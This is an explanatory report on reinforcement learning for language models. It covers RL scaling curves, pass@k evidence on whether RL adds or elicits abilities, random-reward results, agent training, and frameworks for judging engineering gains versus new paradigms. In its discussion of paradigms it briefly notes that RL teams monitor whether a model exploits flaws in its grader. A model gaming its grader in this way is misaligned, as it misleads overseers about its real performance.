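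Their finding on repeated problems is more useful to developers who are short of good tasks. The team kept total training fixed and varied how often a 7-billion-parameter model trained on each problem. Training on each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 times led to overfitting. A developer might therefore manage with far fewer distinct problems than training attempts, but would still need harder ones as the model improved.

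### What a ceiling on a fixed test does not show

A pass rate can't exceed 1, so every curve on a fixed test must flatten eventually, even if the model is still getting better. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points but removes nine-tenths of the errors. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the steps fail independently, the same gain on each step raises the chance of completing the task from 12% to 82%.

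*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that the choice of performance measure affects how well results can be extrapolated to more compute. It used small networks that play two video games, and their average game score was hard to extrapolate. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues also compared every pair of trained networks on the same 1,024 game levels, counted how often each network scored higher, and converted the results into chess-style Elo ratings. These ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A line fitted to runs of up to $10^{17}$ operations predicted the ratings at $10^{19}$ to within about 80 points in both games, equivalent to about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning a comparison.

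Both predictions were too high, so the Elo curves may also be starting to flatten. In one game, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 98 points, less than half of what the fitted line implied. These networks are very different from language models, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law covers all RL tasks. But their results show that a curve can look flat on one measure and steep on another.

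RL follows a higher scaling curve when it starts from a better base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where the whole training process takes little enough compute to repeat many times. They pretrained models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared when the team trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and started RL from 14 different points in its pretraining.

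If this holds for frontier models, each RL run could level off while successive releases keep improving, because each release starts from a stronger base. It would also be hard to tell how much of the progress came from RL and how much from pretraining. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one small model. In a simulation based on the fitted laws, the best share was 20 to 28% for models of 50 to 680 million parameters. Ord's suggested balance between pretraining and RL would put the share at 25%, within that range, but chess models this small are weak evidence about what a frontier company should do.

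Adding new tasks also restarts the curve. A model may have little left to learn from contest mathematics but a great deal from repairing software. A company that adds thousands of software environments changes the training data, which the scaling law holds fixed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) suggests asking whether a reported gain raised the ceiling, got the model there faster, or only changed what the test measured. A headline score alone can't show which of these happened.

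The most relevant curves are unpublished. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL run at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, far below the 20% that Epoch AI had estimated for R1. Their own longest run used as many GPU-hours, on newer processors. But they note that RL compute rose about as sharply from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as it had from o1 to o3, and frontier companies don't publish controlled comparisons at that scale. In April 2026, Meta reported smooth gains from RL on its Muse Spark model, where pass@1 and pass@16 both rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps. Those scores were on the training data, so they may overstate performance on new problems. The published experiments also almost all use short problems with a single checkable answer. Khatri and colleagues leave RL on agent tasks to future work, although developers now direct much of their RL at such tasks.

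## Does RL add abilities or bring out those the base model has?

A scaling curve shows how much RL improves a model but not where the improvement comes from. RL might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more likely to give solutions it already produced occasionally, which researchers call elicitation. If RL only does elicitation, its gains will end once the model reliably gives the solutions the base model could already produce, and further progress will depend on pretraining.

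The usual test compares the base and RL-trained models' pass@k at small and large k. If the base model solves as many problems in 256 attempts as the RL-trained model does, RL has probably just made existing solutions more frequent. If the RL-trained model solves problems that the base model still fails after hundreds of attempts, RL seems to have added an ability.

### Base models catch up with enough attempts

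Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, against versions other groups had trained with RL. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most tests and 1,024 on contests with few problems.

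The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

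The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the fall in pass@256 came after step 150, when the model was still improving quickly on its training problems but hardly at all on new ones. That looks like overfitting to a small problem set. At step 150, the base model's lead was less than a point, and another algorithm, Reinforce++, finished slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256. These runs are good evidence that RL added little coverage, but weaker evidence that RL must reduce it.

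After RL, a model can score higher than its base model at k = 1 and lower at k = 256 because the two measures depend on different problems. Suppose a test has 90 ordinary problems, which the base model solves 20% of the time, and 10 unusual ones, which it solves 2% of the time. RL then raises the success rate on the ordinary problems to 80% but lowers it on the unusual ones to 0.1%, perhaps because they need a method that rarely led to a reward in training.

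| k | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 72.0% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 92.3% |

By k = 256, both models have solved all the ordinary problems, so they differ only on the unusual ones. The base model has a 99.4% chance of solving an unusual problem within 256 attempts ($1 - 0.98^{256} = 0.994$), while the RL-trained model has only a 23% chance. Most users would still prefer the RL-trained model.

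### Lucky guesses, single attempts and short runs

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right. A base model might likewise score well at large k, when it is allowed many attempts, by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the chains of thought behind rare successes. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, after they removed the questions that were easiest to guess, five of six did, with one more case unclear. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

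Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used a stricter measure, counting an attempt as correct only if an automated verifier accepted both the reasoning and the answer. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the DAPO algorithm stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. The verifier can make mistakes, and the hand checks covered few problems. Guessing may therefore explain part of the base models' recovery in mathematics, but it can't easily explain the programming results.

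Even pure elicitation can be very valuable. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 50% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 200 to 2, which makes the model useful to people who can't check 200 answers. The RL runs by Yue and colleagues also left most of the possible gains from elicitation unrealized. After 450 steps, pass@1 on new problems had risen less than a third of the way from the base model's pass@1 to its pass@256. With all six algorithms they compared, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

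Those runs were also short. Nvidia's ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps and reported that longer training did widen the range of problems the model could solve, mostly on tasks where the base model had been weak. Performance then levelled off. In *BroRL*, a follow-up from an overlapping team, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted training from that point with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, and the model began improving again. Further training with 16 attempts eventually made it worse.

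Larger groups of sampled answers are more likely to include a rare correct solution, which RL can then reinforce. Small groups can also make some correct answers less likely, because raising the probability of the sampled answers lowers the probability of others, which can include correct answers missing from the sample. In a simulation with 10,000 correct choices among 128,000, Liu and colleagues found that small samples made some correct choices less likely, while very large samples did not. This may explain some of the lost coverage in other experiments, and it suggests that part of the loss comes from how developers run RL.

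### Training that reached further

Whether RL adds abilities seems to depend on how much the base model has left to learn. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) (2025) tested this with models of 100 million parameters, small enough that they could control all the training data. They pretrained the models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems of various lengths. They counted an answer only if every step was correct.

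On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues had found with full-sized models. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on longer problems by as much as 42 points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped much less because the base model almost never solved one.

RL still needed pretraining to include some relevant examples. In another experiment, the team varied the share of pretraining text with simple problems set in a second fictional context. RL failed to carry the model's skills over to harder problems in that context when the share was zero or 0.1%, but succeeded even on the hardest when it was 1%.

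These experiments suggest why tests on contest mathematics look so unfavourable to RL. Developers pretrain models on a great deal of mathematics, and when a base model can already solve 96% of a test within 256 attempts, RL has almost no room to expand what it can solve. RL has done better on less familiar tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. After training on worked examples but before RL, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts. After RL, it solved 96.3%, and it solved more problems within 8 attempts than the earlier model did within 256. Of about 300 problems, the RL-trained model solved 33 that the earlier model did not, and missed one that the earlier model solved.

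Earlier results had been mixed. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the project that supplied many of the models Yue and colleagues tested, reported that RL raised pass@k by 13 to 30 points for values of k up to 128. When RL begins may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to unfinished base models and found that it improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. When the models learned from worked solutions before RL, RL only concentrated them on answers they could already give. But 32 attempts are too few to show whether the unfinished models could have matched their RL-trained versions with more attempts.

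### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising evidence that RL brings out abilities the base model already has comes from training with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, setting the reward for each answer to 1 or 0 by coin toss. Its score on 500 standard problems rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1 points. Spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

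Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clip keeps the effects of random rewards from cancelling out. A token with a probability of 90% can't become 20% more likely, so the clip limits only decreases in its probability. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most, which for this model included working through problems in Python code without running it. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of the answers with code were correct, against 28.0% of the rest.

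That habit can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code 90% of the time instead of 65% would have added only about 8 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers two further explanations. The official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, lowered the base model's score considerably, so much of the apparent gain came from learning to handle the template. The model also seemed to have memorised parts of the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of each problem, could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model, correct rewards clearly worked better, and weak or misleading ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

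Memorisation isn't the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used freshly generated arithmetic problems and copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model saved at different stages of its training. Early copies gained little even from correct rewards. Later copies learned from correct rewards but not from random ones. Copies from mid-training, the late stage that uses more focused data, sometimes improved a great deal with random rewards. One copy's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% while it trained on questions made of random tokens, as long as the prompt still told it to solve a maths problem.

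That was the best of 32 runs, and choosing the best run by its score adds information that the random rewards lacked. Average gains were much smaller. In one comparison of two copies trained on exactly the same answers and rewards, the copy from mid-training gained 13.7 points on average and the copy from the end of pretraining gained 2.9. Copies with the same test score can differ greatly in how ready they are for RL. With correct rewards, two OLMo copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

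These results show that almost any intervention can bring out some abilities in a well-prepared model. They also weaken general conclusions drawn mainly from Qwen2.5, including some from Yue and colleagues, because few other models respond this way.

### A change in preferred strategies

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model on the same mathematics problems, then examined how their other skills changed. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse, so improvement in mathematics didn't predict how a model's other skills would change.

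Coverage also rose on some tests and fell on others. Pass@1024 usually fell on mathematics tests, even as pass@1 rose. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. RL can therefore widen or narrow a model's coverage, and a study of one model on one kind of test can easily find either.

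The team compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search. Such strategies aren't necessarily new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 will miss it 44% of the time.

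The team's mathematical model shows how both effects can arise without any new strategies. It treats each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Under simplifying assumptions, RL keeps the strategies that the training problems support most strongly, drops the rest, and preserves the base model's relative preferences among those it keeps:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\text{valid}) = \frac{\pi_0(\text{kept and valid})}{\pi_0(\text{kept})}$$

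Here $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy, and a valid strategy is one that works on the new problem. Suppose the base model chooses algebra 50% of the time, casework 30% and exhaustive search 20%, and training keeps only algebra and casework, in the same ratio. On a problem that needs casework, the chance of choosing correctly rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. On a problem that needs exhaustive search, it falls from 20% to zero. Real training doesn't usually eliminate a strategy completely, but the example shows how the same update can help on one task and cause forgetting on another.

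### Agents and long tasks

Most of these experiments used problems that a model answers in one go. An agent that uses tools must get a whole sequence of actions right, and in that setting the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one becomes less clear.

Suppose a task has 15 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, independently. It completes the task about once in 33,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 0.8%. It completes a similar five-step task 3% of the time, which is often enough for RL to learn from. If RL on five-step tasks raises its success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the 15-step task about one time in five, and its pass@256 will be nearly 100%. The model can then do a task that the base model almost never could, without having learned any new kind of step.

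The 2026 experiments on agents broadly fit this picture, though some are less conclusive than they sound. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for answers, then gave the base and RL-trained models 64 attempts at each question. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the RL-trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. The RL-trained model gained five questions that the base model had missed and lost one that it had solved. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 22% of the time. With another 100 questions that required two independent searches, the totals were ten gained and two lost, which is harder to attribute to chance. Both models solved 84 of 100 mathematics questions, a subject the RL training did not include. Zhai and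 colleagues also found that RL had mainly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and improved how it combined the information it found.

*KARL* (2026) reports a bigger effect in a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of RL on biomedical research questions, the better of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the base model. In a related experiment on web research, the trained model solved 37.2% of the problems at least once that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. But the base model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed 16 times. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 85% chance of failing all 16, so the base model would probably have solved some of those problems in another 16 attempts without any training.

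*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model with its RL-trained version in identical situations partway through a task. The trained version chose the better next action in only 47% of cases in a programming environment and 43% in a grid game. After a deliberate mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. RL improved recovery from errors more than it improved individual decisions.

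That kind of improvement depends on the model having enough turns. RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 by 7 to 20 points in four environments when it had the full number of turns, but with a quarter of them it did worse than the base model in all four. The weakness came from the training set-up, and Zhu and colleagues fixed it without a new algorithm. When they varied the turn limit during training, the model beat the base model at both settings.

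### Pachocki's elicitation thesis

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the broadest version of the elicitation claim in November 2026. He described AI development as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model, and then bringing out the model's latent capabilities with prompting, fine-tuning or RL. He thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better pretraining, which OpenAI tracks through the model's loss on held-out text. His example is GPT-4, which could already use a chain of thought productively. This led OpenAI to develop the ability further and eventually to build its reasoning models.

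Pachocki called this picture simplified and acknowledged an important limitation, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ enormously in capability, depending on what happens after pretraining.

The thesis that RL brings out latent abilities is also hard to disprove unless it sets a limit on attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so anything it learns to write was "latent" in a trivial sense. A fairer test would give a base model good prompting and thousands of attempts, then compare it with a model trained from it with RL. If the RL-trained model solved whole classes of problems that the base model never solved, calling those abilities latent would explain little. OpenAI could run this test on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which reportedly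 share a base model, but outsiders can't.

It would also count against Pachocki's view if a model with worse pretraining loss regularly overtook a better one after more RL, including on tasks outside its RL training. In small chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, however, models with lower loss scored higher after the same RL. Another counterexample would be a skill that RL taught from nothing. This is possible in principle, since Go programs have learned from scratch, but Yue and colleagues argue that language is different because there are so many possible texts that a model without useful habits would almost never earn a reward. The experiments in which RL worked in a context only if at least 1% of the pretraining text covered it support their argument.

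The evidence best supports the view that RL builds on things the base model already does at least occasionally, and that better pretraining gives it more to build on. But RL can combine and strengthen those behaviours until the model solves problems that its base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. Each improvement can make harder solutions common enough for RL to reinforce, so the set of solutions available to RL can grow after pretraining ends. A base model's pass@256 is a poor estimate of how far RL can improve it, and nobody has published a better estimate for a frontier model.

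## How to tell an engineering gain from a new paradigm

An engineering gain gets more from a known method, through efficiency, data, stability or scale, without changing what limits the method. A new paradigm is a method that gives developers a new resource to scale, or changes the slope or ceiling of the scaling curve. RL could count as a new paradigm even if it mostly strengthens abilities the base model already has, because the definition doesn't depend on where the abilities come from.

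In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly distinguished "shifting the curve" from "shifting the paradigm". He wrote that AI companies regularly find ideas that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes twice, and very occasionally ten times, and that they spend the savings on better models. A paradigm shifts when developers start scaling something different, or add a new type of scaling to the old one. He counted RL on chains of thought as a paradigm shift.

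### Kuhn and Dosi

Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm" in his 1962 book on scientific revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought that science alternates between normal periods, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework, and revolutions, in which they replace it. Revolutions differ from normal science in kind, not just in speed. Kuhn also used "paradigm" more narrowly for a piece of work that others treat as a model. Such work suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and it sets a standard for judging the solutions. OpenAI's o1 did all of this. It gave researchers new problems, such as keeping long RL runs stable, and they could judge success by whether accuracy kept rising with compute.

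Much of Kuhn's account doesn't carry over to AI. The scientific revolutions he describes follow a crisis, discard some earlier achievements, and leave scientists without a common measure for comparing the old and new theories. Developers of reasoning models kept the pretraining stage and added another. They can also give reasoning models and earlier models the same test and measure the compute each one used.

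Giovanni Dosi adapted the idea to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), though he acknowledged that the parallel with science might be tenuous. Dosi and Nelson's later restatement, in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (2009), is more useful here. They describe a technological paradigm as a body of practice and knowledge that guides which problems engineers work on and how. Improvements within a paradigm follow a fairly steady direction, or trajectory. Dosi and Nelson call such progress "normal" however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for a change of paradigm. For example, microchips improved exponentially for decades, mostly through efforts to make circuits smaller. Classifying recent RL progress as engineering therefore doesn't imply that it will slow down.

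Dosi and Nelson also point out that a new paradigm changes which quantities engineers try to improve. Designers of electronic valves worried about heat loss and vacuum quality. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation far more. Reasoning models brought a similar change. Pretraining teams mainly watch the loss on held-out text, while RL teams also watch answer length, the share of problems the model sometimes solves, and whether it is exploiting flaws in the grader.

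### Six tests

| Test | What to measure | Result that favours a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | Both methods' scores at the same total compute, over several runs | The gain remains |
| Tuning | The old method's score after an equal effort to tune it | The old method still falls short |
| Curve shape | Scores at three or more budgets, at least a hundredfold apart | A steeper slope or higher ceiling |
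| Scale | How much compute the new method saves at small and large budgets | The saving grows |
| New resource | Scores as one new input increases and the others stay fixed | Scores keep rising over several tenfold increases |
| Untrained tasks | Scores in domains that the training left out | Broad improvement |

An advance counts as an improvement in method only if it beats the old method at equal compute. *SetGRPO* (2026) describes a GRPO variant that raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.4 to 60.3 but used 25% more GPU-hours. The extra compute alone could explain the gain only if ordinary GRPO improved by about 49 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That is much steeper than o1's curve, so the variant probably did help, but only a longer run of ordinary GRPO could confirm it.

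The choice of baseline can matter even more. *C-GRPO* (2026) tests a method that uses a calibration step to decide how many answers to sample per problem. The method averaged about 10 answers and scored 57.2% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 54.8% for GRPO with 32 answers and 53.1% for GRPO with 10. Most of the saving was therefore available by changing one setting in GRPO. *C-GRPO* judges the 4-point gap at 10 answers to be about as large as the noise in a single run, and claims no significant gain in accuracy at equal compute.

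A fair comparison also requires trying to make the rival method perform well. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares GRPO with distillation. The researchers expected the objection that they had set up distillation badly, so they searched for a better configuration. GRPO still used compute more efficiently than every version of distillation with an outside teacher.

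An efficiency gain can shrink as runs get bigger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that sampling two answers per problem instead of 16 cuts the compute for generation eightfold, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and code tests. But *IsoCompute Playbook* found that sampling more answers per problem worked better at high compute. In one experiment, a model generated 256 answers per problem to estimate the average reward but trained on only 64 of them. It did no better than a model that generated just 64, while training on all 256 improved performance. Sampling more answers therefore seems to help because the model learns from a wider range of attempts, which two answers can't provide.

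A higher ceiling or a steeper slope is good evidence of a new paradigm only if the old method was working properly. The precision fix in the ScaleRL experiments raised the fitted ceiling more than many new algorithms do, but only because the method had been running below its own limit.

The resource test also needs a rule, because almost any new dataset could count as a new resource. A sensible rule is to ask whether the old method could already use that input to improve performance. By this rule, a program that checks answers was a new resource, because pretraining can't learn from it directly, while ten thousand more software tasks only add to a familiar one.

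Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* argues for using this test alone. The essay identifies four breakthroughs in AI since 2012 and matches each to a source of data that had just become usable at scale: labelled images for deep networks, web text for transformers, human preferences for chatbots, and automatic checkers for reasoning models. The methods were much older; policy-gradient RL, the family that includes GRPO, dates from 1992. The essay concludes that the next paradigm will come from a new source of data, such as video or robots, rather than from a better version of RL.

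The essay probably goes too far in suggesting that researchers might have managed without the transformer by using older networks such as the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Later measurements suggest that an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match the transformers of 2023. Web text was useful at that scale only because someone had found a way to learn from it with much less compute.

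The test on tasks the model wasn't trained on measures how broadly a method helps. Breadth matters a great deal to forecasters, but it is a poor guide to whether the method is new. Better pretraining data can improve a model at almost everything without changing the method, and a method that lets training use a new resource could help only with chess.

### Slope or shift

Suppose the known method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute $C$, starting from 0 at $C = 1$. A developer trains one model with a new method at $C = 10$, and it scores 20. The new method might be ten times as efficient, with a score of $10\log_{10}(10C)$, or it might have twice the slope, with a score of $20\log_{10}C$.

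| Compute $C$ | Known method | Ten times as efficient | Twice the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Both explanations fit the release, but their predictions differ by 10 points at $C = 100$ and by 20 at $C = 1{,}000$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the general form, in which capability equals $k\log_{10}C + b$. Greater efficiency raises $b$ and shifts the whole line up, while a change in $k$ changes its slope. Any mixture of the two with $k + b = 20$ also fits the release. With $k = 15$ and $b = 5$, for example, the score at $C = 100$ would be 35.

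A second release may not settle the question either. Suppose the developer's next model uses $C = 100$ and scores 40. Doubling the slope would produce that score, but so would a new method that was ten times as efficient, followed by another tenfold saving from engineering. Outsiders usually see only a series of releases in which compute, data and method all changed together.

The developer can test the two explanations by keeping the method fixed and varying the compute. This doesn't require training a bigger model. At $C = 1$, the two explanations predict 10 and 0, and the run uses a tenth of the original run's compute. But a straight line may not hold in very small runs, as with the RL methods that start slowly and overtake others later.

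The usual measure of a new method's advantage is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to rise to match the new method's score. In the example, the new method scores 20 at $C = 10$ and the old method would need $C = 100$ to match it, so the gain is 10 under either explanation. At $C = 100$, the gain is still 10 if the new method is only more efficient. If the slope has doubled, the old method would need $C = 10{,}000$ to match the new method's score of 40, so the gain rises to 100.

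### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Most estimates treat algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left after counting capital and labour. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight or nine months. Even so, growth in compute accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance. The transformer alone improved performance as much as multiplying compute by 3 to 46 would have.

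These figures imply a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations one at a time to find the source of the gain. Most of them saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the same changes in one model saved only a factor of 7.9. Some improvements evidently solve the same problem, so adding one reduces what the next can save.

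The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The team extrapolated both curves to 2023 compute budgets and got a factor of 352. By contrast, the smaller changes made to transformers since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

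The gain from one other change also grew with scale. Developers had been following a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. A corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the corrected rule account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The total explained gain was about 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold, and it depends on extrapolating across several powers of ten from models with at most 29 million parameters.

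Chinchilla scaling shows why no single test is enough. Its benefit grew with compute, as a new paradigm's would, but it came from dividing the same compute better between model size and data. The old rule for dividing compute was wrong, and the error mattered more as models grew. Careful enough tuning of the old method would have found the correction.

Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. They considered a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. Algorithmic efficiency across the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, because that gain is always a factor of two. The method is the same throughout the series, and the 63% growth appears only because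 the LSTM falls further behind as the models get bigger.

The same thing could happen with RL. If reasoning models have a steeper curve than GPT-4o, comparing each new release with GPT-4o would seem to show rapid algorithmic progress for years, even if researchers had stopped improving RL in 2025. Comparing each method with the one just before it is a better way to tell whether researchers are still finding new ideas.

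Published rates also vary with the data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reports a much faster rate. It tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score on a broad index, and finds that this halves about every two months. Part of that rate may reflect imitation, because developers who are catching up can learn from the output of the models they are trying to match.

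### What reasoning was worth

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from o1-style training. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thought this gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests.

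The estimate is rough because it relies on few data points and on guesses about which models share a base. Epoch AI also ignored other improvements to pretraining, which may have led it to underestimate the gain. More importantly, the method counts only training compute. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their base models, but they write much longer answers, which take more compute to generate.

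When the compute used to write answers is included, a tenfold gain in training compute can still be a loss overall for a model that people use heavily. Suppose training the base model takes 1 unit of compute and serving it to users over its lifetime takes $s$. A reasoning model that needs 20% more training compute and writes answers 30 times as long uses $1.2 + 30s$ in total. The alternative is to use ten times as much compute for pretraining. If the developer splits the increase evenly between a larger model and more text, the model is about 3.2 times as large, and the total is $10 + 3.2s$. The reasoning model uses less compute only if $s$ is below about 0.33. In practice, users can save long answers for hard questions, which favours reasoning, and there isn't enough text for many more tenfold increases in pretraining.

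### Classifying o1, GRPO and agents

o1-style RL is a new paradigm, mainly because it opened new resources. Developers could improve a model by adding problems with automatic graders, and again by letting it write longer answers, which earlier models couldn't use well. Better tuning of GPT-4o seems unlikely to have closed its large gap with o1 on the AIME.

The evidence about slope is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep best described reasoning models on three of four measures. But that trend tracks progress over time, and RL compute was growing very quickly during the period, so it doesn't show that each tenfold increase in compute produced a larger gain than before.

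Results on untrained tasks are also mixed. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, only about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken were among those that barely improved. But benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and RL works best on tasks with such answers, so the share of real tasks that gained little is probably higher.

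R1 came out of the same paradigm as o1. It got most of the public attention, but Amodei thought it essentially replicated o1, and that DeepSeek's real innovation was V3, the base model released a month earlier, which used compute and memory unusually well.

GRPO is an engineering gain because it needs less compute than PPO without changing what the model learns from. Its many variants are engineering gains too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sorts them by which of five parts of GRPO they modify, and describes every one as GRPO "with one or two axes swapped". For example, MC-GRPO replaces the mean reward with the median, which is less noisy when groups are very small. S-GRPO rewards the model for stopping early when it already has the right answer, which shortens answers by 35 to 61% without reducing accuracy. This saves a lot of money for anyone who pays for tokens, but it doesn't give developers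 anything new to scale.

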